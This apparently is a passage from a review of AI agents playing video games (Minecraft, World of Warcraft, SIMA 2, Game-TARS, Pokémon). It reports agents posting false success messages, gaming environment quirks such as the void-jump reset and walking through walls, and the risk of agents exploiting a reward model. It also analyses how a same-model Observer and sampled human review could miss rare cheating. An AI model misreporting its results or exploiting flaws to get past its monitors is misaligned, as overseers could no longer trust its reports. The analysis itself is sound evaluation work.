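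The agents had the tools of a coding agent, including a workspace for code, a command line and web search. For the game itself, they had only Mineflayer and its pathfinding plugin, which plans a route around obstacles. Each agent kept a private memory and wrote to another that the whole team could read. The players talked through the game's chat. A fifth instance, the Observer, followed the run without playing, to check the players' claims against the record and report any cheating.

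The agents had no curriculum, critic or ready-made skill library, but they produced rough equivalents. They kept 42 helper functions available between programs. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting, and a function with the fix later appeared in 655 programs written by all four agents. Faldor and colleagues list this under emergent behaviour, which slightly overstates it, because the agents had been asked to make reusable tools and share notes. They had not been asked to take on roles, but after ten minutes one agent, janesick, proposed a division of labour. Another, auratian, answered with a different plan within a minute, and the team soon had a scout, a miner, a toolmaker and a builder for the first portal.

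The run took 27 hours and 14 minutes and 2,783 programs, of which 22 percent ended in an error. At Gemini's introductory list price, it cost about $520 up to the win. (Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* gives $810 as the final cost, but that covers the whole session, including the Observer and a day of activity after the win.)

The players died 605 times, or once per player every eleven minutes. Infobae's *Gemini de Google logra terminar Minecraft después de 27 horas* (2026) attributes 351 deaths to ordinary monsters, 69 to the dragon, 67 to water, 57 to the void and 47 to lava. Acting through programs probably contributed to the deaths. Each player had a program running only about 40 percent of the time, and the rest of the time its character stood exposed to danger while the agent read and thought. One of the helper functions was a background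 loop that kept a bot afloat in water.

### Finding the stronghold

The dragon lives in a separate dimension, the End. To get there, players must find a portal in an underground stronghold and activate it with Eyes of Ender. They craft the eyes from ender pearls and blaze powder, and the powder comes from creatures in another dimension, the Nether. The team took more than six hours to bring blaze powder back, partly because janesick burned to death while carrying twelve units of it.

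A thrown Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold. One throw gives a direction but no distance, so janesick threw two eyes from different places. The program recorded each eye's position every 50 milliseconds and worked out the direction of its flight. On the map, with $x$ running east and $z$ running south, the first throw started at $(17.5, -164.5)$ and went in the direction $(0.324, -0.946)$, mostly north and a little east. The stronghold should lie somewhere on that line and also on the line from the second throw. Where the lines cross, both coordinates agree:

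$$x_1 + t_1 u_1 = x_2 + t_2 u_2, \qquad z_1 + t_1 v_1 = z_2 + t_2 v_2.$$

Here $(x_i, z_i)$ is the starting point of throw $i$, $(u_i, v_i)$ is its direction, and $t_i$ is the distance from there to the crossing. The program checked that the lines were not almost parallel, then solved the two linear equations for $t_1$ and $t_2$. The crossing was at $(432, -1376)$, about 1,280 metres from the first throw. The portal room was at $(463, -1406)$, so the estimate was off by $\sqrt{31^2 + 30^2} \approx 43$ metres.

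Human players also use this trick, and Gemini had very likely read about it. But the world was new, so the coordinates could only have come from the game. Gemini applied its general knowledge of what an Eye of Ender does to make a correct statement about one particular place, and this kind of grounding can't come from memory alone.

The agents nearly lost the eyes on the way to the portal when auratian drowned while carrying all twelve. Dropped items in Minecraft vanish after a few minutes, so both auratian and janesick told a teammate, bulicame, exactly where the eyes were and when they would disappear. With two and a half minutes left, bulicame picked them up. The portal was active 13 hours and 17 minutes into the run.

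### The healing crystals

The fight in the End then took nearly 14 hours, about half of the run. Between attempts, the agents read data about the dragon from the game and wrote rules for one another. One rule was never to wait on the platform where players arrive, and another was to approach the dragon only while it perched. The rules covered how to survive and when to attack, but the dragon kept returning to full health.

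About 21 hours into the run, auratian pointed out that ten crystals on top of tall obsidian pillars were healing the dragon. It also worked out that the players could reach the crystals without a pickaxe by stacking dirt beside each pillar, climbing it, punching the crystal and digging back down by hand. The team took another four hours and 40 minutes to destroy all ten crystals, and gyldenia destroyed six of them. The dragon died 39 minutes after the last crystal was destroyed, when bulicame struck the final blow with 2.5 of 20 health points left.

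Any guide to the fight explains early on that crystals heal the dragon. Faldor and colleagues say that Gemini has extensive knowledge of Minecraft from its training data, so it is hard to believe that this fact was missing. Yet the agents had been able to enter the End for more than seven hours before auratian connected the crystals with the dragon's health. A model can evidently have a fact and not use it when it is needed. The agents had spent those hours refining a plan that could not work, like the agents in *OdysseyArena* that settled on a poor strategy too early.

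### Two false reports

The instruction to report honestly is a form of steering, and two incidents bear on how well it worked.

In one case, a program written by auratian announced in the chat a success that had not happened. Two minutes later auratian retracted the message, explaining that "my previous chat was an unguarded script branch". The program had posted the message without checking whether the previous step had succeeded. An agent that acts through code writes its messages before it knows the outcome, so a bug can produce a false statement without any intention to deceive.

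In the other incident, janesick reported coming back with twelve blaze powder one second after burning to death. Within three minutes, gyldenia compared the claim with other evidence and pointed out the contradiction. A similar bug may have caused janesick's report, but Faldor and colleagues don't give the cause. The check matters more than the cause because a false report can mislead everybody in a team with a shared memory, just as a useful fix can spread to hundreds of programs.

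Both corrections are desirable, but they don't show that the instruction caused them. To test that, researchers would have to run some teams with the instruction and others without it, and count the false messages. The two examples also don't show how many errors the agents missed. The players sent only 229 messages before the win, and the server logged every death and achievement, so somebody could check all the factual claims that the log covers.

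### Play or exploit?

The agents read the dragon's internal state, including the number of its current behaviour phase. This is privileged state, because a human player has to infer it from watching the dragon. Reading it gave the agents a substantial advantage over a human player, but it is hard to call this disobedience, because the researchers chose to supply Mineflayer, which makes the state available as standard.

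Emptying the End is a closer call. At one stage the dragon got stuck. The game stops simulating a region when no player is there, so the agents decided to leave the End all together and let the dragon reset. The quickest way out is to die, because a dead player returns to their bed in the ordinary world. Seventeen and a half hours into the run, all four jumped into the void within six minutes. (Some of the 57 deaths in the void were therefore deliberate.)

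Faldor and colleagues point out that human players also jump into the void as a shortcut, and the agents used no forbidden command. But the reset depends on how the software manages unused regions, which has nothing to do with fighting a dragon. The instructions permit any means within the rules of survival mode but forbid exploiting flaws in the environment. They don't settle whether the dragon resetting when everybody leaves is a rule or a flaw.

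The reset was a workaround, and probably an acceptable one, because it only gave the agents another chance at a working dragon, which they still had to beat. It would have been specification gaming if they had produced the message that the dragon was dead without killing it. The same habit of looking for useful quirks in the software would still be worrying in a setting where a quirk led straight to the reward.

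### What the Observer could see

The Observer flagged no specification gaming, and the researchers found none when they reviewed a sample of the logs by hand. How reassuring this is depends on what specification gaming would have looked like.

Some claims are easy to check completely. The server log records the achievement for freeing the End, and a search through all the programs shows that none used a server command. None made a network request either, but this is weaker evidence that the agents played without online help, because they had a web search tool outside their programs. Faldor and colleagues add that neither the players' chat nor the Observer's report mentions a web source.

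An exploit that nobody anticipated is much harder to find. The Observer followed the whole session, but it was another instance of the model it was monitoring. If Gemini tends to classify a trick as fair play, the Observer is likely to do the same. Human reviewers don't share that weakness, but they read only a sample of the programs, and Faldor and colleagues don't give its size. Suppose the reviewers had read 300 of the 2,783 programs, chosen at random. If a single program had exploited a flaw, they would have missed it 89 percent of the time. Even with 26 such programs, they would have missed all of them about 5 percent of the time. A review like this can rule out widespread cheating, but it could easily miss a rare trick, even one that decides a game.

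Researchers could pause or stop the run at any time but had no reason to, so it provides no evidence about how the agents would have responded to an interruption.

### One run, and a much faster one

Faldor and colleagues describe a single run, their first attempt. A setup that works only one time in twenty could still succeed on its first attempt, so the result is weak evidence of reliability. None of the press reports, the latest from Infobae on 20 October 2026, mentions anyone repeating the run.

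The conditions were also favourable. On Easy difficulty, monsters deal less damage and hunger can't kill a player. Mineflayer gave the agents the exact positions of nearby blocks and creatures, including blocks behind solid rock. An agent that plays from the screen, as Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 does, has a much harder task. The run tested whether Gemini could turn its existing knowledge of Minecraft into working programs, not whether it could learn an unfamiliar game.

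A month earlier, a community project called AI Bengineering had reported that a single agent, running mostly on Claude Opus 5, killed the dragon. The agent called 37 ready-made Minecraft tools instead of writing control code. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* gives most of the figures for this run.

| | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
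| Players | 4 | 1 |
| Means of acting | programs the agents wrote | 37 ready-made tools |
| Difficulty | Easy | Normal |
| Time to kill the dragon | 27 h 14 min | 3 h 56 min |
| Programs or tool calls | 2,783 | 388 |
| Deaths | 605 | 1 |
| Cost | about $520 | about $93 |

On a harder setting, the lone agent was about seven times faster and died once. This doesn't show that Claude plays Minecraft better than Gemini, because the two runs differ in nearly everything and each is a single success. The tools are the most plausible explanation for much of the gap. When people have already written and debugged a reliable way to fight or travel, the model only has to decide when to use it. The Gemini agents had to discover, through hundreds of deaths, what such a tool would need to do.

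This also affects Faldor and colleagues' claim to be first. They call their run the first end-to-end completion of Minecraft by AI agents "to our knowledge", but only on the condition that people had written no game-specific tools and scouted no world in advance. They acknowledge the Claude run and another community project, which killed the dragon on Peaceful difficulty in a world chosen for speedrunning. The condition is reasonable because it separates what the model did from what its developers did.

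### World of Warcraft without the screen

A run by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also from October 2026, took the same approach further in World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game in which players complete quests for characters in a large shared world. According to the developer of agent-wow, an open-source program that connects agents to the game, Astra completed every quest in the starting zone for orcs in 40 minutes, without dying and without seeing any images.

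Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* describes an agent that played on a private server with no ready-made functions, even for walking or fighting. The agent wrote a module that collected 28 types of message from the server, and a Python script that turned them into a picture of its surroundings and sent commands back. It also wrote a program that planned routes using the server's own navigation data.

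It also looked up the quests in the server's database files, which list who gives each quest and where creatures appear. The developer compares this to a human player spending hours on a fan site. The comparison is partly fair, but a fan site can be wrong or out of date, whereas the server runs on the data in these files. An agent with access to them has little left to discover about the world. So although the run is good evidence that Astra can write software for an intricate system, it is weak evidence that Astra can find its way in a world it has to explore.

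The map data differed from the intended world in a few places. 克雷西 (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra盲打魔兽世界，40分钟刷穿新手村*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that the agent walked through walls where the game's collision data was missing, and that the developer counts this as exploiting a bug. The agent may not have detected the bug, because its route planner treated those places as open ground and it had no picture of the game to show that a wall should be there.

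## SIMA 2: following instructions from the screen

SIMA 2, an agent from Google DeepMind, plays many different 3D games by looking at the screen as a human does, unlike the agents that played Minecraft by writing programs. To get wood in Minecraft, a human player has to find a tree in the picture, turn towards it, walk up to it and hold down a mouse button until the wood breaks.

SIMA 2's predecessor, SIMA 1, came out in March 2024. Google DeepMind (2024) emphasised that the aim was to build a general agent that follows instructions, not to achieve high scores. SIMA 1 learned more than 600 skills, such as turning left or opening the map, but it was limited to the vocabulary of its training data and could not produce text. SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite trained further on games. Flash-Lite is a small, fast model that accepts both text and images. Google DeepMind (2025) announced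 SIMA 2 in November 2025, and the technical paper, *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), followed in December.

### Pixels in, keystrokes out

SIMA 2 receives the user's instruction and a stream of video frames, but has no access to the game's internal state. At intervals, the harness adds the latest frame to a history that also contains earlier instructions and the agent's own reasoning and replies. The model then writes text in a fixed format, and at each step it can choose to include any of reasoning, a reply to the user and a short sequence of actions. A program converts the actions into mouse movements, mouse clicks and presses of any of 96 keys.

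SIMA 2 can learn about the current state of the game only from the picture on the screen. Unlike Voyager, it gets no error messages. If it swings an axe at a tree from slightly too far away, the only sign of the mistake may be that the tree looks unchanged.

The game also keeps running while the model computes its response, so the SIMA Team chose Flash-Lite, which responds faster than the more capable Gemini Pro. They limit the history for the same reason, which gives SIMA 2 a short memory. Associate professor Julian Togelius calls real-time play from visual input alone "hard mode" in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

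Developers can make the task easier by changing the interface. *GameWorld* (2026) prompts a model called Seed-1.8 to press keys in one setup and to pick from a list of named actions in another. *Player-1* (2026) mentions an agent called Jev that reacts quickly because it reads a structured text description of the game instead of screenshots.

### Instructions before and after the act

Most of SIMA 2's training data comes from people playing in ten environments: three built for research and seven commercial games, including *No Man's Sky*, *Valheim* and *Goat Simulator 3*. Some participants played freely and described afterwards what they had done. Others worked in pairs. A "setter" watched the game and gave instructions, which a "solver" carried out.

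What a model learns from a recording depends on whether the instruction came before or after the play. Suppose a player goes to look at a ruin, comes across some berries and picks them, then labels the recording "gather the berries". A model that imitates this recording learns that gathering berries starts with a walk to a ruin. When a setter gives the instruction first, the solver's actions are a response to it. Free play is still useful because it is more varied and natural.

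Neither kind of recording contains the player's reasoning, so the SIMA Team picked a fairly small number of good recordings and had Gemini Pro add reasoning and dialogue that fitted what was on the screen. They call the result bridge data because it connects language with action. Some examples show the agent correcting a mistake, and others teach it to stop by showing it doing nothing once it has finished.

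Gemini Pro wrote the reasoning in the bridge data after the game was played, so it may not match what the player was thinking. ByteDance Seed (2025) describe a similar agent in *Game-TARS* and consider it nearly impossible to reconstruct a player's thoughts from a recording, so they asked players to think aloud instead. Some players stopped playing while they talked, so the training data contained a lot of reasoning with no accompanying action.

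After the imitation stage, the SIMA Team trained the agent with reinforcement learning. Each task consisted of a saved game state, an instruction and a function that checked the result. The agent earned a reward for completing the task, or for correctly answering a question about its surroundings. People suggested most of the tasks after exploring from random points in the games, and the researchers dropped any that a human couldn't finish in time.

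During training, some tasks carried extra rewards intended to make the agent follow instructions better and be easier to control. The SIMA Team doesn't specify which behaviour earned these rewards or report how an agent trained without them behaves, so their effect is unknown.

### Checking that the agent obeyed

The SIMA Team's simplest tests are in the research environments and Minecraft, where a program can read the true state of the game and check, for example, whether the agent has lifted a cube. Commercial games rarely expose their state, so there the program reads text on the screen or looks at pixel colours and the agent's key presses. For tasks that no program can check, five people watch a video of the attempt and each decide whether it succeeded. (*GTAGym* (2026), a later test set based on *Grand Theft Auto V*, shows agents only screenshots but checks success in the game engine.)

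An automatic check can easily pass an agent that succeeds by luck. Suppose the instruction is to open the map, and the program looks for the word "map" on the screen. An agent that presses every key in turn will eventually open the map, and it would pass if the check ended at the first match. Where it makes sense, SIMA 2's tests therefore require the text to stay on the screen for several seconds.

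On some tasks, the agent also fails if it takes more than a set number of actions after finishing. For example, an agent asked for one stone might pick it up and then keep collecting more. An ordinary check would record a success at the first stone, whatever the agent did next. But a user who wants to give another instruction needs the agent to notice that it has finished and wait.

Other tests chain several instructions together. The agent receives each instruction after completing the previous one, and it passes only if it completes them all. If an agent succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time, and the steps are independent, it will complete a chain of four about 41 percent of the time ($0.8^4 \approx 0.41$). In practice the steps are unlikely to be independent, because each task after the first starts wherever the previous one left the agent, perhaps facing a wall with a menu open.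 Tests of single tasks can't reveal this problem because they start from a saved state that somebody has prepared.

These are better measures of control than a game score, but they leave out interruptions, which are also important. An agent that stops after chopping down a tree may not stop when somebody tells it to halfway through. The SIMA Team doesn't describe any test of this. They also report overall success rates without saying how often SIMA 2 did what the user asked and then failed to stop.

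### Results in familiar games

In the environments it had trained on, SIMA 2's average success rate was about twice SIMA 1's and close to that of experienced human players, on both the automatic tests and those judged by people. SIMA 2 nearly matched humans at interacting with things and moving objects, but was further behind at gathering resources and fighting. Hunting a deer in *Valheim*, for instance, typically requires crouching, approaching from downwind, striking quickly, and chasing the deer if it escapes.

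Human players had the same time limits as the agents, and some tasks lasted only three seconds. People often failed because they weren't paying attention at the start, the connection lagged, or they couldn't work the controls as smoothly as the agent. The SIMA Team also measured people without the time limits and treats that higher score as an approximate upper bound. It is a better measure of whether people know how to do a task, though the score with limits is fairer for judging speed.

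To test whether the game training was necessary, the SIMA Team gave ordinary Gemini models the automatic tests from the ten training environments. The team put considerable work into prompts that would make the models produce actions in the right format, but Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2 percent of tasks and Pro on 7.0 percent. The team concludes that training on text and images doesn't by itself produce the ability to act in such worlds.

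This seems right for the Gemini models of 2025, but the figures don't separate the possible causes. A model might misread the picture, choose a bad action, or choose a good one too late. The SIMA Team doesn't say whether the game waited while Pro computed its answer. If the game kept running, a slow model had little chance on a three-second task, however well it understood the scene.

### Results in new games

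Two held-out games test whether SIMA 2's skills transfer: ASKA, a Viking survival game first sold in June 2024, and Minecraft, using a set of tasks called MineDojo. In both, SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's (the paper gives "over 10%", which presumably means points).

SIMA 1 completed two of 50 types of Minecraft task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed 26. Each type came with 15 different starting worlds, so completing 26 types does not mean a success rate of 52 percent. An agent that succeeded only once in each of 26 types would have succeeded in 26 of 750 worlds, or 3.5 percent. SIMA 2's lead over SIMA 1 shows that it did better than 3.5 percent.

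The SIMA Team also recruited people who played video games but had never played Minecraft or ASKA, and gave them written instructions on the controls and basic mechanics. On their first attempts, they succeeded about 19 percent of the time on 16 of the Minecraft tasks and about 32 percent of the time on 25 ASKA tasks. The team suggests that SIMA 2's initial ability is approaching that of a person new to the game, but warns against reading too much into direct comparisons. People mostly failed because they ran out of time, while agents failed because they explored badly. The baseline also describes a very brief stage, since people stop being beginners after two or three tasks.

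SIMA 2 already has a lot of knowledge about Minecraft from Gemini. The SIMA Team chose the game partly to see whether the agent could use this knowledge. ASKA is a fairer test of learning from the screen, because much less had been written about it.

Some of the best evidence of grounding comes from individual examples. In *No Man's Sky*, a user asked SIMA 2 to find out what some egg-shaped objects were made of. It walked over to one, read the text that appeared, and replied that they seemed to be plants containing carbon. The question didn't contain this information, so the agent had to get it from the game. In *The Gunk*, a game that was new to it, SIMA 2 used the on-screen words "absorb" and "hold" to work out that it should hold down the left mouse button to suck up slime. With a person giving it instructions, it got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of the game.

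SIMA 2 can also follow instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all of its game data was in English. The small model that Carta and colleagues trained in their grid world almost always failed in French. SIMA 2's task was easier, because Carta and colleagues also translated the observations and action commands, whereas SIMA 2 acts by pressing keys, which are the same in every language. The SIMA Team gives no success rates for languages other than English, so it is unclear how reliable this ability is.

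### What the training cost

Training a model on something new can damage what it already knows, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The risk is greater when the new data consists of keystrokes, which look nothing like the text the model learned from. To limit the damage, the SIMA Team mixed the game recordings with some data of the kind Gemini was originally trained on. They then tested the agent on code, mathematics and science. The table shows the change in each score as a percentage of the original model's score.

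| Subject | After imitation | After imitation and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The SIMA Team calls this "only a minor regression", which is fair for code but generous for science and mathematics. If the original model got 60 of 100 science questions right, a relative fall of 19.5 percent would leave it with about 48. The team also says reinforcement learning did no significant further damage. After that training, the loss on code doubled, the loss on science grew and mathematics partly recovered, but without margins of error it is hard to know which of these changes are real.

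SIMA 2 kept most of its general ability. This is a good result, because other models trained only on actions have lost the ability to hold a conversation. But the claim that an agent can learn to act without sacrificing its reasoning is too strong. The three tests are also narrow, and don't show whether game training weakened anything else Google had taught Gemini, such as refusing harmful requests.

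One way around the loss is to leave the difficult thinking to another model. The SIMA Team connected SIMA 2 to Gemini Pro, which periodically looked at the recent video, gave SIMA 2 its next instruction and kept a summary for itself. A user told the combined agent to do the opposite of everything they said from then on, and when they said "go right", it went left. SIMA 2 usually follows only its latest instruction, so it needed Pro to keep the earlier one in force. This matters for control because many useful instructions, such as never to enter a certain building, have to last for a whole session.

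### Practice without people

SIMA 2 can also improve at a new game without further human demonstrations. One copy of Gemini, the task setter, uses the current view of the game to propose a task the agent could probably do from there. After SIMA 2 attempts the task, another copy of Gemini, the reward model, scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The SIMA Team then trains the agent on its scored attempts, and the cycle repeats. The task setter can identify the agent's weak skills and propose more tasks that practice them.

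The team first tried this on a fixed list of tasks in ASKA, such as picking up sticks or putting out a campfire. At the start, SIMA 2 succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it passed all of them and scored higher on average than people with hours of experience in the game.

However, this score came from the same kind of model that had provided the rewards. If the reward model makes a systematic mistake, training will encourage the agent to exploit it, and the score will still go up. For example, an agent that has to put out a fire might learn to turn away until the fire is off the screen. Researchers couldn't detect this specification gaming from the scores alone.

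Even random mistakes by the reward model can matter when a task is difficult. Suppose the agent succeeds in 50 of 1,000 attempts. The reward model marks all 50 as successes, but also marks 5 percent of the 950 failures, about 48, as successes. Nearly half of the attempts it marks as successes are then failures, although it classifies more than 95 percent of all attempts correctly.

The SIMA Team adjusted the reward model's instructions until its scores agreed with human preferences, but only on a small set of attempts. The model's scoring guide also rewards agents for avoiding unnecessary actions. This helps with control, but a person who looked around before completing the task could score lower than an agent that went straight there. Beating the human score is therefore weaker evidence that an agent is better at the task.

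A second experiment in ASKA is more convincing. The SIMA Team ran the full loop, with the task setter choosing what to practise, and then instructed the improved agent by hand. The agent built a shelter within an hour and got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2. The shelter exists in the game however the reward model scores the video, so the agent must have learned some real skills.

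Checks like this are harder in Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates 3D worlds as the player moves through them. Genie 3 generates the pictures directly, so no game program records where objects are. After practising in city scenes, SIMA 2 improved on most of the tasks in natural scenes it hadn't practised in, such as walking to a red mushroom. But the only measure of success was Gemini's assessment of the video, and human raters would have been a useful addition. The same concern applies to *PlaySuite* (2026), a large benchmark of open-source games that also uses a model to judge videos of play.

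### Game-TARS

Game-TARS came out in October 2025, a few weeks before SIMA 2's announcement, and also plays from the screen with a keyboard and mouse. ByteDance Seed trained it on more than 20,000 hours of play from about 500 games, plus other data.

They ran into a problem that affects anyone who trains an agent to imitate people. Somebody who walks across a field holds down the W key the whole way, so more than 90 percent of the recorded actions are the same as the previous one. A model can predict most of them by repeating itself, without looking at the screen. To prevent this, ByteDance Seed gave repeated actions less weight in training:

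$$w_t = \gamma^{\,k_t - 1}, \qquad \gamma = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $k_t$ is the number of steps in a row, including this one, with the same action. If the player holds W for four steps, they count for 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛. With this change, the model predicted fewer of the recorded actions correctly, 47 percent instead of 59. But its accuracy on changes of action rose from 12 to 39 percent, and its success rate in Minecraft fights rose from 14.5 to 22.2 percent. The original model had looked better on paper because it was good at predicting that nothing would change.

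Habits also interfered with instructions. Even when the prompt defined the up arrow as jump, the model might press the space bar, because that is the jump key in so many games. ByteDance Seed responded by randomly reassigning the keys during training. The prompt for one recording might define X as "move forward", so the model had to read the prompt to know what each key did. This is a sensible remedy for the kind of overfitting that Carta and colleagues found when they replaced "go forward" with a synonym. But ByteDance Seed doesn't report how well the agent follows unfamiliar key assignments with and without this change.

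They did test whether the agent benefits from reasoning before it acts.

| When the agent reasons | Minecraft tasks completed | Reward in Doom | Score in 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55% | 13.2 | 445 |
| At every step | 45% | 7.2 | 986 |
| At selected steps | 63% | 11.5 | 924 |

Reasoning at every step doubled the agent's score in 2048, a number puzzle, but nearly halved its reward in Doom, a fast shooting game, partly because of the delay. The reasoning also sometimes led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had already reached a goal, and it stopped. This grounding failure comes from the model's own text. Once the model has written that the enemy is dead, it may rely on that statement even though the enemy is still on the screen.

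In Minecraft, Game-TARS completed 72 percent of tasks that involved exploring and handling objects, and 66 percent of fights. The best earlier results in the comparison were 42 and 32 percent. Minecraft was in its training data, so these were new tasks in a familiar game. ByteDance Seed also tested it on four browser games that were new to it, and it beat first-time human players in two of them. But the games paused while the model computed, so it had unlimited time to react. The reported score was also the best of at least five runs, compared with the best score among at least four people. The result shows that the model's skills transfer to some extent, but not that it could keep up with a person in real time.

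### Do newer models still need game training?

The 7.0 percent figure for Gemini Pro is about a year old, and general models have improved a great deal since. Nobody appears to have published a newer figure for the same tests, which use commercial games that Google DeepMind licensed for the purpose. The Gemini 4 Argon run in Minecraft is not a substitute for one, because the agents acted through code.

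*AtariBench* (2026) comes closer, testing Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and other general models on 20 Atari games. The strongest ranked well above an agent that pressed buttons at random, so they can evidently turn a picture into useful actions. But small agents trained for a single game came first in 14 of the 16 games where they were available for comparison. These results can't replace the 7.0 percent, since Atari games are two-dimensional, have few controls and don't involve following a user's instructions. They do suggest that game training still gives an agent a large advantage in fast games.

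Google may already be using a general model for some of what SIMA 2 did. *Google DeepMind dévoile en aperçu de recherche Genie 4*, an October 2026 report on the successor to Genie 3, says that Gemini 3.8 Flash can act inside the worlds Genie 4 generates. The model follows the incoming frames, breaks a goal into steps, checks that each action has worked and changes its plan when the user intervenes. The report gives no success rates and doesn't say whether this version of Gemini was trained on any games.

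## Pokémon and ARC-AGI-3: how much the harness contributes

The two Minecraft runs that killed the dragon used different models and harnesses, so it was hard to tell how much the model and the harness each contributed. Pokémon and the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 provide better evidence because developers have tried the same model in more than one harness. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

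Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue are nearly identical versions of a 1996 Nintendo game. The player walks from town to town, catches creatures called Pokémon and trains them in battles. To finish, the player has to beat eight gym leaders, then the Elite Four, and finally the Champion. The game mostly waits for the player's next button press, so a slow model is at less of a disadvantage than in Minecraft.

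### Three streams

Claude Plays Pokémon began streaming on Twitch in February 2025. David Hershey of Anthropic had started it as a side project the year before and tried each major new Claude model on it. Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* reports that in the early days it was a big deal when Claude left the player's house and found Professor Oak, who hands out the first Pokémon. On the public stream, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a paragraph of reasoning before every button press and sometimes spent days in Viridian Forest, an early maze. Hershey's harness included a memory system where Claude could record what it had learned.

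Joel Zhang, a developer with no connection to Google, started Gemini Plays Pokémon on 28 March 2025. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, describes two runs of Pokémon Blue. Zhang built the harness during the first run and changed it whenever Gemini had difficulty. He wanted partly to find out how little of the picture he had to turn into text for Gemini to play the whole game. The harness read information from the game's memory, which is privileged state, and let Gemini call a separate copy of itself to plan a route.

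Another independent developer, Jonathan Verron, built GPT Plays Pokémon. According to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint, both GPT and Gemini had beaten the original game by January 2026 and Claude had not, although this "may have more to do with the varying harnesses". The streams therefore don't show which company had the best model. Gemini's first run also doesn't show what the model could do without help, because Zhang was solving some of its problems by changing the software.

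Agents before these streams also had a lot of support. *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions an agent from the startup nunu.ai that earned the third badge in Pokémon Emerald, a later game, with the help of a pathfinding algorithm and human intervention.

### Loops, false beliefs and panic

HK01's *小孩輕鬆通關AI竟卡關Pokémon四天？* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 once spent four days circling a gym because it didn't realise that one of its Pokémon had to cut down a tree blocking the way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would spend hours acting on a guess. Hershey still considered this progress, since earlier models kept acting on a wrong guess almost indefinitely.

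Gemini had a similar problem in Pokémon Blue, where thirsty guards block the way into a city until the player brings them a drink from a vending machine. In the 2004 remakes, the player needs an item called Tea instead. *Gemini 2.5* reports that Gemini spent many hours looking for the Tea, which doesn't exist in the version it was playing. Like the ALFWorld agent that tried to heat a tomato on the stove, Gemini acted on information that was correct for a different world.

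Notes can make a false belief last longer. If the agent writes "I need the Tea to enter the city" in its list of goals, the harness puts that list into the model's input on every later turn, and the model keeps reading its own guess as if it were a fact about the game. By then, the harness may have deleted the observations that led to the guess, so the agent can no longer check it against them. *Gemini 2.5* calls this "context poisoning" and says it can take a very long time to undo. An agent could help prevent it by recording where each note came from, so that it could distinguish what a game character said from what it had assumed.

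Google also found that Gemini's reasoning got worse when its Pokémon were close to fainting, and called this "panic". During these episodes Gemini sometimes stopped using the route planner, although the planner would have helped it get out of danger. "Panic" here describes the model's behaviour and isn't evidence that the model felt anything.

In *POKÉLLMON*, Hu, Huang and Liu (2024) describe an older agent that played only Pokémon battles and behaved similarly. Against a strong opponent, it tended to keep swapping its Pokémon instead of fighting. The researchers called this "panic switching" and added a step to make the agent's choices more consistent. The finished agent won 49 percent of its ranked online battles against people.

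### Which models have finished

The table lists the finishes by language models that named sources report.

| Model | Game | How the model saw the game |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | partly as text, with data from the game's memory |
| a GPT model | Red or Blue | not stated |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Blue | not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | FireRed | pictures only |
| Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | screenshots |

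FireRed is one of the 2004 remakes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports GPT-5.6 Sol's finish. The claim about Claude Fable 5 comes from Strands Agents, which publishes its own agent harness. None of these sources reports that any Claude model has finished the original Red or Blue.

The last two rows suggest that strong models no longer need a harness that reads the game's memory for them. They may still have had other help, because "vision-only" describes what the model sees and doesn't rule out a system for keeping notes.

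These models also had many chances to learn about Pokémon in training, as with Zork. Newer games reduce this problem. GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ends. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) found that the best models win more than 90 percent of games at the easiest setting but at most 20 percent at the hardest. A few months earlier, the best models could barely win at all.

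### Jev, a player that only chooses

A program called Jev finished Pokémon Red on 23 September 2026, in less than a week. Jev receives a list of options with some facts about each, picks one and outputs a confidence level for its choice. It is not a language model, and it can't read the screen or write text.

Jev had a great deal of help. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* describes how Claude Opus 5 watched the game's log and rewrote the options whenever Jev got stuck. The harness's change log had 474 entries, most of which paired a failure with its fix. For instance, Jev had walked into a closed entrance 53 times and crossed the same ladder 124 times in ten minutes. Opus also cut the text Jev received by about two-thirds and replaced numbers with words. The developer, Andrew Boyd, also used viewers' tips to improve the options.

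Christian Mathiesen built a separate Jev agent whose harness reads the game's memory and lists the legal options. In his first version, Jev chose the buttons directly and never left Pallet Town, where the game begins. The difference between the two versions shows how much of the game a good list of options can handle for the agent. If the list includes "walk to the next gym", for example, Jev doesn't have to find the gym or the route to it.

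Neither developer seems to have tested how much Jev's choices mattered. They could have replaced Jev with a program that picks from the same list at random. If that program had also got far, the list would account for most of the progress. Boyd's run also depended on Opus 5 while it was under way, so the run is better regarded as a joint result of Jev, Opus and Boyd than as evidence that a small decision model can play Pokémon.

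### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

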